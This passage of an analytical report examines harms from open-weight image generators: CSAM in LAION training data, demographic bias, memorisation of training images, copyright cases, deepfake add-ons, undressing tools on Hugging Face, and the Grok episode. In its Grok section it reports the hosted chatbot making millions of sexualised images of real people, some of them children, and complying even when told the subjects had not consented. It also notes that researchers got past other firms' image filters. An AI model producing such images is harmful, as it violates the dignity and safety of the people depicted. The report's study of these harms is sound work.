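LAION (2024) disputed such estimates. It compared its list with more than 16 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations, added Thiel's findings, and found 2,236 matches. LAION called this a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images that somebody had already identified, and LAION's exact fingerprints would miss a resized copy. Dead links also matter less for models already trained on the pictures. LAION had computed its fingerprints in early 2023, so nearly all the matching pictures must still have been online then, months after Stable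 Diffusion's release.

Stable Diffusion was not necessarily trained on every image on Thiel's list. LAION's English entries included 788 of the listed images, and the first stage of training covered at most about a fifth of all the English entries. If the listed images were as likely to be used as any others, that stage included up to about 165 of them among 485 million pictures. Later stages may have added more or repeated the same ones.

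The effect of so few images is hard to judge. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, the Stanford report suggests that the images probably had some influence, but that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sex. The report describes identical copies of one image as a greater concern, because they could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

### The withdrawal and the cleaned list

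LAION took down LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its findings. LAION complained that it had learned of them from Bloomberg, although the Stanford group had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers usually warn the organisation responsible first, and an earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the datasets sooner. However, messages on LAION's chat server, which 404 Media read, show that its leaders had known since 2021 that the datasets might contain abuse images.

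LAION had tried to keep abuse images out of its list. According to Thiel, the team used a model to compare each picture with a set of keywords, some of which were poor choices. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that this kind of model has not learned to recognise. Thiel thought a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was compiling the list.

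Removing the links to abuse images afterwards was harder, because anyone who compared a corrected list with the old one could have found them. LAION therefore removed far more entries than it needed to from Re-LAION-5B, the corrected list it published on 30 August 2024. One version leaves out about 65 million entries that combine a high estimate for sexual content with suspicious text, and a stricter version leaves out about 176 million. The illegal links are hidden among these millions, so people with the old list can delete everything missing from the new one without revealing which links were illegal. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal private information about children.

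About 5.5 billion entries remain in the new list. Anyone could download the old list, but people who want the new one have to state their affiliation and accept conditions. LAION asked users of the old list to switch but could not make them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean or recall when no central host holds the pictures.

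### Why the trained models stayed in circulation

Cleaning the list did not change Stable Diffusion. Hundreds of thousands of small adjustments produced its weights, and deleting a picture's address does not undo the adjustments that picture caused. A developer would have to train a new model or try to erase the unwanted concept.

Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models rather than the datasets. He estimated that people had made thousands of models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them specialised in sexual pictures. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire models based on version 1.5 unless they had added safety measures, and that hosts stop distributing them where feasible. Nine days after publication, Thiel knew of no developer or host that had removed one.

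Runway took version 1.5 off its Hugging Face page, as PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) noted in early September. By then the weights had been public for nearly two years, and people could keep sharing their copies.

### Stereotypes in pictures of people

In their own tests, DALL·E Mini's developers noticed that most of the people in its images were white. Doctors and scientists were mostly white men, while nurses and secretaries were typically women. The images were blurred, and the developers judged them informally.

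Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, measured the same tendency in Stable Diffusion. They prompted it for "a photo of the face of" a person in each of ten occupations and generated 100 pictures per prompt. To classify the faces, they took photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, averaged CLIP's embeddings of the photographs for each group, and assigned each generated face to the group whose average it most resembled.

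By this measure, 99% of the software developers the model generated were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. All the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were female. The model exaggerated differences that exist in American workplaces. The percentages are approximate because CLIP is itself biased and the method assigned each face to one of only two genders and three races.

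Pictures of objects also tended to look North American. Bianchi and colleagues compared images from prompts that didn't name a continent with images from prompts that did. For "a photo of a front door", 99% of the results were closest to the North American versions, as were all the back yards. Rewording a prompt did not always remove bias. When they asked for a poor white person, most of the faces still had dark skin, sometimes with blue eyes.

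In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues wanted to avoid assigning a race or gender to people who do not exist. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named an ethnicity and a gender, such as "woman" or "non-binary person", and had a program sort them into 24 groups by appearance. They then used each of three systems to generate 210 pictures for each of 146 occupations, and matched every picture to the nearest group. This let them count how often a system's occupation pictures fell into groups that came mainly from prompts with the word "woman".

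The table compares those counts with US employment figures. It ranks the occupations by their share of female workers and shows the lowest, middle and highest fifths.

| Occupations | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

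DALL·E 2, the only closed system, had the strongest bias. In occupations where women make up nearly half the workforce, only 6% of its pictures fell into the groups associated with women. It also did worst on race. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, where 22.1% of the workforce is Black, 4.5% of its pictures fell into groups associated with Black people, compared with about 16% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Most of the researchers worked for Hugging Face, which benefits from the popularity of open models, but they published their code and pictures so others could check the results.

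DALL·E 2's figures are surprising, because OpenAI had changed the system in July 2022 to make its pictures of people more diverse. Bianchi and colleagues had also seen a range of skin tones when they asked DALL·E 2 for people at work. OpenAI may have applied the change on its website but not in the programming interface that Luccioni and colleagues used. They could not find out whether it had, and did not know whether they were using the same model from one day to the next.

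Filtering may have contributed to the differences, given its effect on pictures of women in OpenAI's training data. The two systems with stricter filters, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, produced fewer women than Stable Diffusion 1.4. This does not prove the filters were the cause, because Stable Diffusion 2 also had a new text encoder and OpenAI had tried to correct the imbalance.

More recent models have improved unevenly. *BiasIG* (2026) compares eight open-weight models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Cascade and Playground 2.5. When prompts did not specify who the person was, all except version 1.5 drew fairly balanced numbers of men and women, but they still did badly on racial diversity. Prompts for several people together also produced stereotyped images. The newest of these models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the open-weight models that Alibaba and others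 released in 2025 and 2026.

*BiasIG* also tries to distinguish a model that has learned too little about a group from one that favours a stereotype. All eight models leaned towards favouring stereotypes. Adding more pictures of an under-represented group might therefore not be enough to correct the bias, and developers might also have to change how the training pictures depict people.

### How often Stable Diffusion copies a picture

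A model that has learned general patterns should produce a different picture each time it starts from different random noise. If it keeps producing the same one, it has probably memorised a training picture. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used this to search Stable Diffusion 1.4 for memorised pictures.

The researchers expected the model to memorise pictures it had seen many times, so they used CLIP to find near-duplicates among the training pictures, which they counted at 160 million. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, 175 million in total. A program flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. To avoid false alarms from plain grey backgrounds, the program divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged how alike two pictures were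 by the tiles that differed most.

The researchers then measured how far each flagged picture was from the training picture:

distance = √(sum of squared differences ÷ number of values)

Each difference is between the same colour value in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this measure, and the researchers counted a picture as a copy if it differed from the original by 0.15 or less. They found 94 copies this way, and checking the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye raised the total to 109.

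The model copied about one in every 3,200 pictures tested, and the researchers had deliberately tested the ones most likely to be copied. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The risk must be far lower for a picture that appears only once. The researchers also tried the 10,000 pictures that differed most from the rest of the training data and recovered none.

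Stable Diffusion is also too small to have stored most of its training pictures in any recognisable form. By the researchers' figures, it has 890 million weights, or fewer than six for each picture.

The count of copies excludes new, recognisable portraits of Barack Obama and imitations of an artist's style. The method also depends on knowing the captions. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods all relied on such help, so they may have missed pictures that a model would reproduce from other prompts.

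Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the copied pictures, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters. About 35% of all the copied pictures carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use. Nasr and colleagues warned that a model trained on private pictures, such as medical scans, could reveal them in the same way.

Several of the researchers worked at Google or DeepMind and could run the same test on Imagen, which reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures. The researchers concluded that Imagen memorised much more than Stable Diffusion, but the comparison is uneven because the 350,000 pictures in the Stable Diffusion test included many with fewer duplicates. Their test of unusual pictures is better evidence. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none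 of 10,000.

Removing duplicate training images, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, would prevent many copied outputs but not all. It might not have stopped Imagen from reproducing the three unusual pictures. Nasr and colleagues attributed this copying to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset.

### The copyright cases

In its London lawsuit against Stability AI, Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion infringed copyright, but the trial covered much less than Getty had planned. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty also dropped a claim about particular generated images after Stability AI blocked the prompts that produced them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

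Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. It argued that the model was an infringing copy and that Stability AI had imported it into the UK. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith accepted much of this argument, ruling that an infringing article does not have to be a physical object. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that she treated offering the weights for download in the UK as importing them. She also found evidence that Getty's pictures had been used in training, probably in the United States.

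The claim failed because Smith decided that the model was not a copy. She wrote, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and result only from patterns that the model learned in training. Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim, which CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes as limited to the first two generations of Stable Diffusion.

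The 109 pictures that Nasr and colleagues recovered seem to contradict Smith's statement. If a prompt can produce a near-identical photograph, the weights must contain enough information to reconstruct it. But, as the law firm Burges Salmon explains, Getty had not argued that the model stored copies of its pictures, so the court did not have to decide how the law should treat a few memorised pictures.

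In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it doesn't contain one, if making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that she refused Stability AI permission to appeal against the trade mark finding, though the company could still ask the Court of Appeal directly. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

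The appeal matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If Getty wins, a developer that trains a model abroad could infringe copyright by letting people in Britain download it. A company that keeps the weights on foreign servers and sends only pictures to British users might not have imported anything.

The artist Sarah Andersen and others sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in California in January 2023. Judge William Orrick allowed their main copyright claims to continue in August 2024, including the argument that Stable Diffusion contains protected works. His preliminary ruling found the claims plausible but did not decide whether the artists were right. In a separate California case, the car photography company Evox Productions accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission, according to Law360's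 *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Germany for downloading one of his pictures while building its dataset. A Hamburg court rejected the claim in September 2024 because German law allows such copying for scientific research, and a higher court upheld the result in December 2025. The case concerned only the making of the dataset, so it did not decide whether a company may train a commercial image generator on the pictures.

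### Why the open systems have the longest list of known faults

Thiel expected people to treat the Stanford findings as an argument against open models. He thought that would be a mistake, since the team could do the audit only because LAION had published its list. He suspected that other companies' training data also contained abuse images, to varying degrees, and wanted outsiders to be able to audit it too. Imagen's training data lends his suspicion some support, since nearly half of its pictures came from LAION-400M, which LAION withdrew in the same review.

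The studies of bias and copying also suggest that a longer list of known faults does not necessarily mean a worse model. DALL·E 2 had a stronger bias than Stable Diffusion in the one study that measured both in the same way, and Imagen memorised unusual pictures that Stable Diffusion did not. Only people with access to Google's data could have discovered Imagen's memorisation, and they could not publish the copied pictures as proof because the training data were private. Google's researchers had reported no problem with overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) in the Imagen paper.

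But releasing the models openly also made their known faults harder to correct. Thiel accepted that hosted models were easier to fix, because the operator can still add controls after release.

Most of this research would still have been possible if the developers had published the training data and kept the weights private. Thiel's audit did not use Stable Diffusion's weights, and the two studies of bias worked mainly from generated pictures. The weights were more useful to Nasr and colleagues, who could generate 175 million pictures on their own hardware without anyone changing the model halfway through. Generating that many with Meta's hosted Muse Image would cost $1.75 million at its 2026 price of $10 per 1,000 pictures.

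Most developers of open-weight models now keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot search the images for abuse or confirm that an output is a copy. Lawsuits give developers another reason for secrecy, since photographers can easily find their own work in a public list.

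## Recorded misuse and the share due to open models

Stable Diffusion's published training data made its faults easier to find, but its misuse is hard to count because anyone can run the published weights at home, where nobody logs what they make. Researchers have to work from what surfaces later, such as finished pictures, shared add-ons and forum posts. Outsiders can count a hosted generator's pictures directly when it posts them in public, as Grok did on the social network X in January 2026. Comparing the known totals therefore probably understates the misuse of open models.

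### Child sexual abuse material

British analysts first noticed AI-generated CSAM in spring 2023, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The foundation is a charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them taken down, and its analysts may legally view them. For their first study, they spent a month on one forum on the dark web, a part of the internet reachable only with software that hides users' identities. Munoz Aroca (2023) reports that they examined 11,108 AI pictures and found 2,978 that broke UK law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them as real abuse images.

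About a year after Stable Diffusion's release, offenders were already making many pictures with image generators. The study covers only one month on one forum, so it can't show how common such pictures were elsewhere or serve as a baseline for the yearly figures that followed.

Those yearly figures count different things. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports, each of which can cover many pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the total number of images and videos, and its *Harm without limits* (2026) gives the number of videos separately. The approximate 2024 figures in the table follow from the 14% rise the foundation reported for all items.

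| What the foundation counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| AI-generated images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |
| Still images alone | About 7,000 | 4,586 | Down by about a third |

Videos account for all the growth. If both totals cover the same kinds of material, the Internet Watch Foundation found fewer still images in 2025 than in 2024. Offenders may have moved to video as the tools improved, or the analysts may have spent more of their time on video. The AI videos were equivalent to about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in the foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. Of the AI videos, 65% fell into the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos.

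All these counts are probably too low. The analysts cannot see material on private devices or in encrypted exchanges, and the AI pictures they see can be hard to tell from photographs. Sometimes they recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened.

Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, told Fortune (2023) in October that companies with closed models, such as OpenAI, seemed to have blocked misuse more successfully. The article named Stable Diffusion as a favourite of people who make abuse images. In 2026 the foundation still called open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders". Its analysts had found 202 models on offer on one dark web forum in December 2025, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

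Offenders on some of these forums also warn one another against hosted generators, including xAI's Grok Imagine, because an operator might trace them. Some forums ban members who try to use one. This is good evidence that logging deters people and that open models let them avoid it. But the evidence comes from analysts' experience on forums whose members care a great deal about anonymity, and people who care less may use other tools.

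Teenagers who fake pictures of their classmates are one such group. In 2024, thousands of sexual deepfakes circulated across more than 200 South Korean schools, universities and military units, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. British children can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 they made 420 reports of images they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These reports cover any kind of editing, and nobody knows which tools the fakers used.

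### Add-ons that depict real people

The link between misuse and public weights is clearest for add-ons, because an add-on works only when attached to a base model. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute collected data on every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on the sharing site Civitai up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, four fifths of them add-ons, with 14,908,183 downloads in total.

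The first of these models appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened and three months after Stable Diffusion's public release. The monthly number of uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its open-weight model Flux, and users added almost 2,400 models in December alone. About 2,800 users had uploaded at least one, but a few had uploaded a large share of the total, including one user who had uploaded 975. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

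The study's best-known figure, that 96% of the models targeted women, comes from a different, smaller sample. Hawkins and his colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, left out the rarely downloaded ones and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 2,008 of those depicted a woman. In the larger set, 97 of the 100 most downloaded models also depicted women.

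The number of people who wanted these files for sexual pictures is harder to estimate. Of the 2,083 models in the smaller sample, 257, or about 12%, also met the researchers' criteria for sexual use, usually because they depicted someone who works in pornography. The true share is probably higher, because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, which gave uploaders a reason not to state the purpose. In the larger set, 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy".

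Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. Their figures do not measure how many images other people made, because someone can download an add-on and never use it, or use it to make thousands. The study also leaves out files shared privately.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) comes closer to measuring which tools people use, by examining 282,154 posts from 4chan communities that make sexual images of people without their consent. Grok, a hosted generator, accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of particular models, and Stable Diffusion, an open one, for 11.7%. However, add-ons, models and file-sharing services made up 67% of the resources that people asked for, and most of that demand was for ways to generate pictures independently.

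Mentions don't measure how many pictures were made with each tool, and someone may name a tool only to complain about it. Three quarters of the mentions were also of models not covered by the two percentages. But the timing of the posts offers another clue. In May 2025 Civitai removed its models of real people, and in July and August users of the forum briefly talked more about where to find such resources. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models again to Hugging Face, so people evidently wanted these files enough to move them.

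### Editing tools on Hugging Face

People can misuse an open model without downloading anything, for example through Hugging Face's Spaces, the browser apps that once included DALL·E Mini. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European research group AI Forensics tested the nine image-editing Spaces at the top of Hugging Face's default ranking on 25 June 2026. It gave each one an AI-generated picture of a woman with a single, plain request to undress her, and seven complied.

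The ranking sorts tools by "relevance", which may not match how many people use them, although news coverage such as Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* described these tools as the most popular. Nine tools and one request are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the researchers made no attempt to disguise what they wanted, so the seven successes show that many of the tools lacked even basic checks. In a wider audit, AI Forensics found signs of an output filter in only 3% of Spaces.

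The group also monitored visitors' requests, partly by setting up its own Spaces. It classed 73% of the requests as sexual, and 83% of those, or about six in ten of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. AI Forensics reported that 6.7% targeted a minor. These percentages probably overstate how often people misuse image editors in general, because visitors to the monitored Spaces may have gone there after other services refused them.

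Public weights made it easy for many people to put such tools online, but Hugging Face ran them on its own site and could have checked the pictures or closed the Spaces. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce these images, which suggests a large host could do the same.

Tools for undressing people are also older than Stable Diffusion. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates the first app to around 2019. Since then, the range of victims has widened and the tools have come to require less skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, notes that people with no technical knowledge can now make an undressed image of someone from one photograph. Many use commercial undressing sites, and a visitor usually can't tell whether a site runs Stable Diffusion, another open model or its own model.

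### The Grok episode

The largest recorded burst of sexualised images came from Grok, a hosted chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns X. In late 2025, X users could reply to someone's photograph, ask Grok's public account to alter it and see the result posted in the same thread. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

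Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual:

| Who counted | Images examined | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues, for the New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from late December to early January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | About 65%, or 3 million in 11 days |
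| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, in a study published on 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The definitions explain much of the difference. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) classified images by clothing, while the New York Times used one AI model to find women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. None of the three could establish whether the people shown had consented. Some users were sexualising pictures of themselves, as Musk had, and others may have asked for people who do not exist.

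The Center for Countering Digital Hate also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center estimated a total of about 23,000 by applying the same rate to all 4.6 million images from the period. Because the estimate is based on only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than the criminal material the Internet Watch Foundation counts, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

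Grok also published the pictures it generated. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that abusers once had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, one reply did all of this, often where the victim could see it. Someone with an open model can make the same picture but still has to find an audience.

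X changed the service within weeks. On 8 January it limited image generation to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of pictures. About a week later it announced that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. The rule did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

Fontana and colleagues measured misuse of Grok on X after these changes. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected a roughly random sample of 2 million public conversations with Grok and analysed 50,041 in which it made a picture. An AI model flagged likely abuse, and one of the researchers checked every flagged case. In 1,526 conversations (3.05%), a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok supplied it. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the figure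 to 2.94%.

This definition is narrower than the ones from January, but the fall from at least 41% to 3% is probably too large for definitions alone to explain. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the remaining cases of abuse, so X could have prevented many of them by suspending those nine accounts, at least until the users opened new ones.

Other operators were stricter than xAI. In mid-January, nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and told Grok that the people shown had not agreed to the changes. Android Headlines reports that Grok made sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 later that month, and contrasts this with rival chatbots' behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the kind of prompts Grok had accepted, while Google's Gemini gave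 mixed results. Stricter filters can still fail, and gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reports that researchers got past the filters on recent image models from OpenAI and Google.

### Political deception

Misinformation was one of Google's reasons for withholding Imagen in 2022. The Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* notes that 2024 began with bold predictions of America's first AI election. By December, Tuquero (2024) was explaining in *‘Not the AI election’* why AI had not defined the campaign. One of the campaign's best-known AI incidents, a robocall to New Hampshire voters that imitated Joe Biden's voice, did not involve an image generator.

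The tools were capable of making deceptive pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, published in March 2024, tested 40 prompts on generators including Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus and Stability AI's DreamStudio, and found that they produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. All three are hosted services, so people did not need to download a model to make such pictures.

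Operators have not become much stricter since. Ahmed and Doyle repeated their spring tests of six image generators in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, and found real safety improvements at only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). The Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest and found inconsistent restrictions, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

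These tests measure what a generator will draw, not whether the pictures deceive anyone. To show harm, someone would have to trace a fake picture to the people who saw it and find out whether it changed their beliefs or votes. That is difficult even for a famous fake, and a picture in a private chat group may never reach a fact-checker. The evidence therefore does not rule out an effect on some voters, but it gives little support to the prediction that AI pictures would dominate elections.

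In 2022, OpenAI's outside testers worried most about harassment and exploitation, which proved a more accurate prediction. Unlike a political fake, which has to survive public scrutiny to work, a sexual image can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake.

### What open models added

The table applies Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk test to each kind of misuse. "Host" here means the operator of a generator or a site that runs or shares other people's models.

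| Harm | Did people need an open model? | Did open models lower the cost or skill? | Could a host have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated CSAM | Not always, but offenders prefer open models and warn one another against hosted ones | Yes; offenders share fine-tuned models and run them without supervision | An operator can block and trace requests on its own service, but not on a private computer |
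| Sexual images made with an add-on of a real person | Yes, unless an operator chose to offer add-ons | Yes; one person trains the add-on and others only have to download it | A sharing site can delete its copy, but not the copies people have downloaded |
| Undressing someone in a photograph | No; such apps existed by 2019, and Grok was a hosted service | Probably, because more people could set up free tools, but Grok was just as easy to use | Yes, on X and on Hugging Face's Spaces; no, for tools that people run at home |
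| Deceptive political pictures | No; hosted generators made them in tests | Probably not much by 2024, because hosted generators were already easy to use | Yes, for its own service, but many operators allowed them |

The answers in the second row are the most certain because add-ons depend on public weights by design. Those in the first row are based mainly on what analysts have seen in offenders' forums. The third row is the hardest to settle because the same kind of picture can come from Grok, a Space, an undressing site or a home computer.

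None of this evidence shows what percentage of the harm is due to open models. Investigators can rarely tell from a finished picture which model made it. The Internet Watch Foundation can sometimes find a model's name in a file's metadata, but people often remove the name. Undressing sites could disclose which models they run, but they have little reason to.

Limited access to the platforms is a further obstacle. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, with posts advertising other undressing tools. Marsh also reports that X blocked research into the problem by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Regulators could at least demand X's records, which would show how many sexualised images Grok made and for whom.

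## What licences, hosting sites and laws can do after release

Nobody holds records like X's for every copy of Stable Diffusion, and its developers cannot recall the weights. But the copyright owners can still sue someone who breaks the licence, a hosting site can delete a file or shut down a tool, and courts can punish people who make or publish abusive pictures.

### What the licences forbid

Stable Diffusion came with a licence called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, where RAIL stands for Responsible AI Licence. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that OpenRAIL licences let people use a model and pass it on freely, but restrict what they may use it for. Stable Diffusion's licence is adapted from the one for BLOOM, an open language model. Stability AI (2023) described Stable Diffusion's licence to Congress as an "ethical use license".

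The restrictions are in an annex, *"Attachment A" from Stable Diffusion's original license*. Among other things, users agree not to use the model or anything derived from it to:

- break any applicable law
- exploit or harm minors
- create or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
- create or spread personal information that could be used to harm someone
- defame, disparage or harass people
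- make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights

The last item has little to do with pictures and is probably left over from the language model's licence. No item specifically mentions sexual pictures of a real adult, though the bans on harassment and illegal use would cover most of them. The first item also makes the licence stricter whenever a country outlaws another use.

Anyone who publishes a modified version of the model has to pass on the licence's restrictions. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, which came with the later model SDXL, allows other terms for a modified version as long as they include at least the same restrictions. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* gives the example of someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and distributes the result. This requirement does not apply to the pictures, which users may sell if they followed the rules when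 making them.

The Freedom of Development Project wrote the *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, a variant of its own licence for models derived from Stable Diffusion, with a section on prohibited uses. The project warns that this section makes the variant "not a free software license", and advises against using it for anything other than these models. Many programmers hold that free software must be available for any purpose, so they would not call Stable Diffusion open source even though anyone can download it.

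Stable Diffusion's licence restricts how the model may be used, which lets the copyright owners act, at least in theory, against someone who uses it to harass a classmate. According to the SDXL licence, its restrictions exist so that the owners can take such action. DALL·E Mini's Apache 2.0 licence has no such restrictions.

The licence is difficult to enforce. The right to sue under it belongs to Rombach and Esser, whom it names as copyright owners, not to the person in the picture. The two researchers would first have to find the user. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but nobody can do that to a model running offline. It is not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, and there is no well-known case of a licensor suing someone for making abusive pictures with Stable Diffusion.

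Non-commercial licences, which several developers used in 2025 and 2026, mainly protect the developer's own sales. Nvidia's research-only terms of November 2026, for example, also cover the code needed to run its image generator, as 凤凰网 reports. Such terms are easier to enforce than OpenRAIL's restrictions because a company that builds a product on the model can be identified, sued and made to pay damages. But a ban on commercial use alone does not cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate for fun.

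### What hosting sites allow and remove

Hugging Face's rules are stricter than most licences. They forbid sexual content created "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. The AI newsletter Transformer found that the company did not enforce them consistently. Its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for making pornography of female celebrities, with explicit file names. Hugging Face removed some of the models the newsletter reported, but not all.

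Transformer's June 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found more tools of this kind, some aimed at sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. That month Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was in Washington to talk to policymakers about open-source AI.

Hugging Face is hard to moderate partly because of its size. By July 2026 it hosted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, according to AI Forensics. But size does not explain why models with explicit file names stayed up, because those names are easy to search for. Editing tools are harder to judge, because the same tool can remove a background or a person's clothes. A list of famous names would not help much, because only 3.6% of the requests that AI Forensics logged concerned a recognisable public figure.

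The few Spaces that did check their output mostly used the filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022.

Civitai, the other large sharing site, banned models of real people in May 2025 because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media. Two and a half years of criticism had not led to a ban. Payment processors cannot control Stable Diffusion's weights, but they can stop a website from taking money.

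### How much a removal achieves

The number of banned models that soon reappeared on Hugging Face was about one-seventh of the number of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. The comparison is crude, since Civitai had probably gained more models by May and people also share files privately. People had already downloaded the models in that count about 430 times each on average, and deleting a model from Civitai did not remove those copies.

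The removal still made the files harder to find, because people can no longer find an add-on of a particular actress by searching for her name on Civitai. This may deter casual users such as bored teenagers, but it will not stop determined offenders, and nobody has measured how many people gave up.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in 2024. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working, but other users put up a mirror on the same site. The OpenRAIL licence allowed this because it lets anyone redistribute the model. A developer that publishes weights under such terms therefore gives up both the legal and the technical means of recalling them.

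Shutting down a Space is more effective, because visitors lose access at once, and those without a good graphics card or the skill to install a model have to look elsewhere. A host can do this without knowing who the visitors are.

### American and British law

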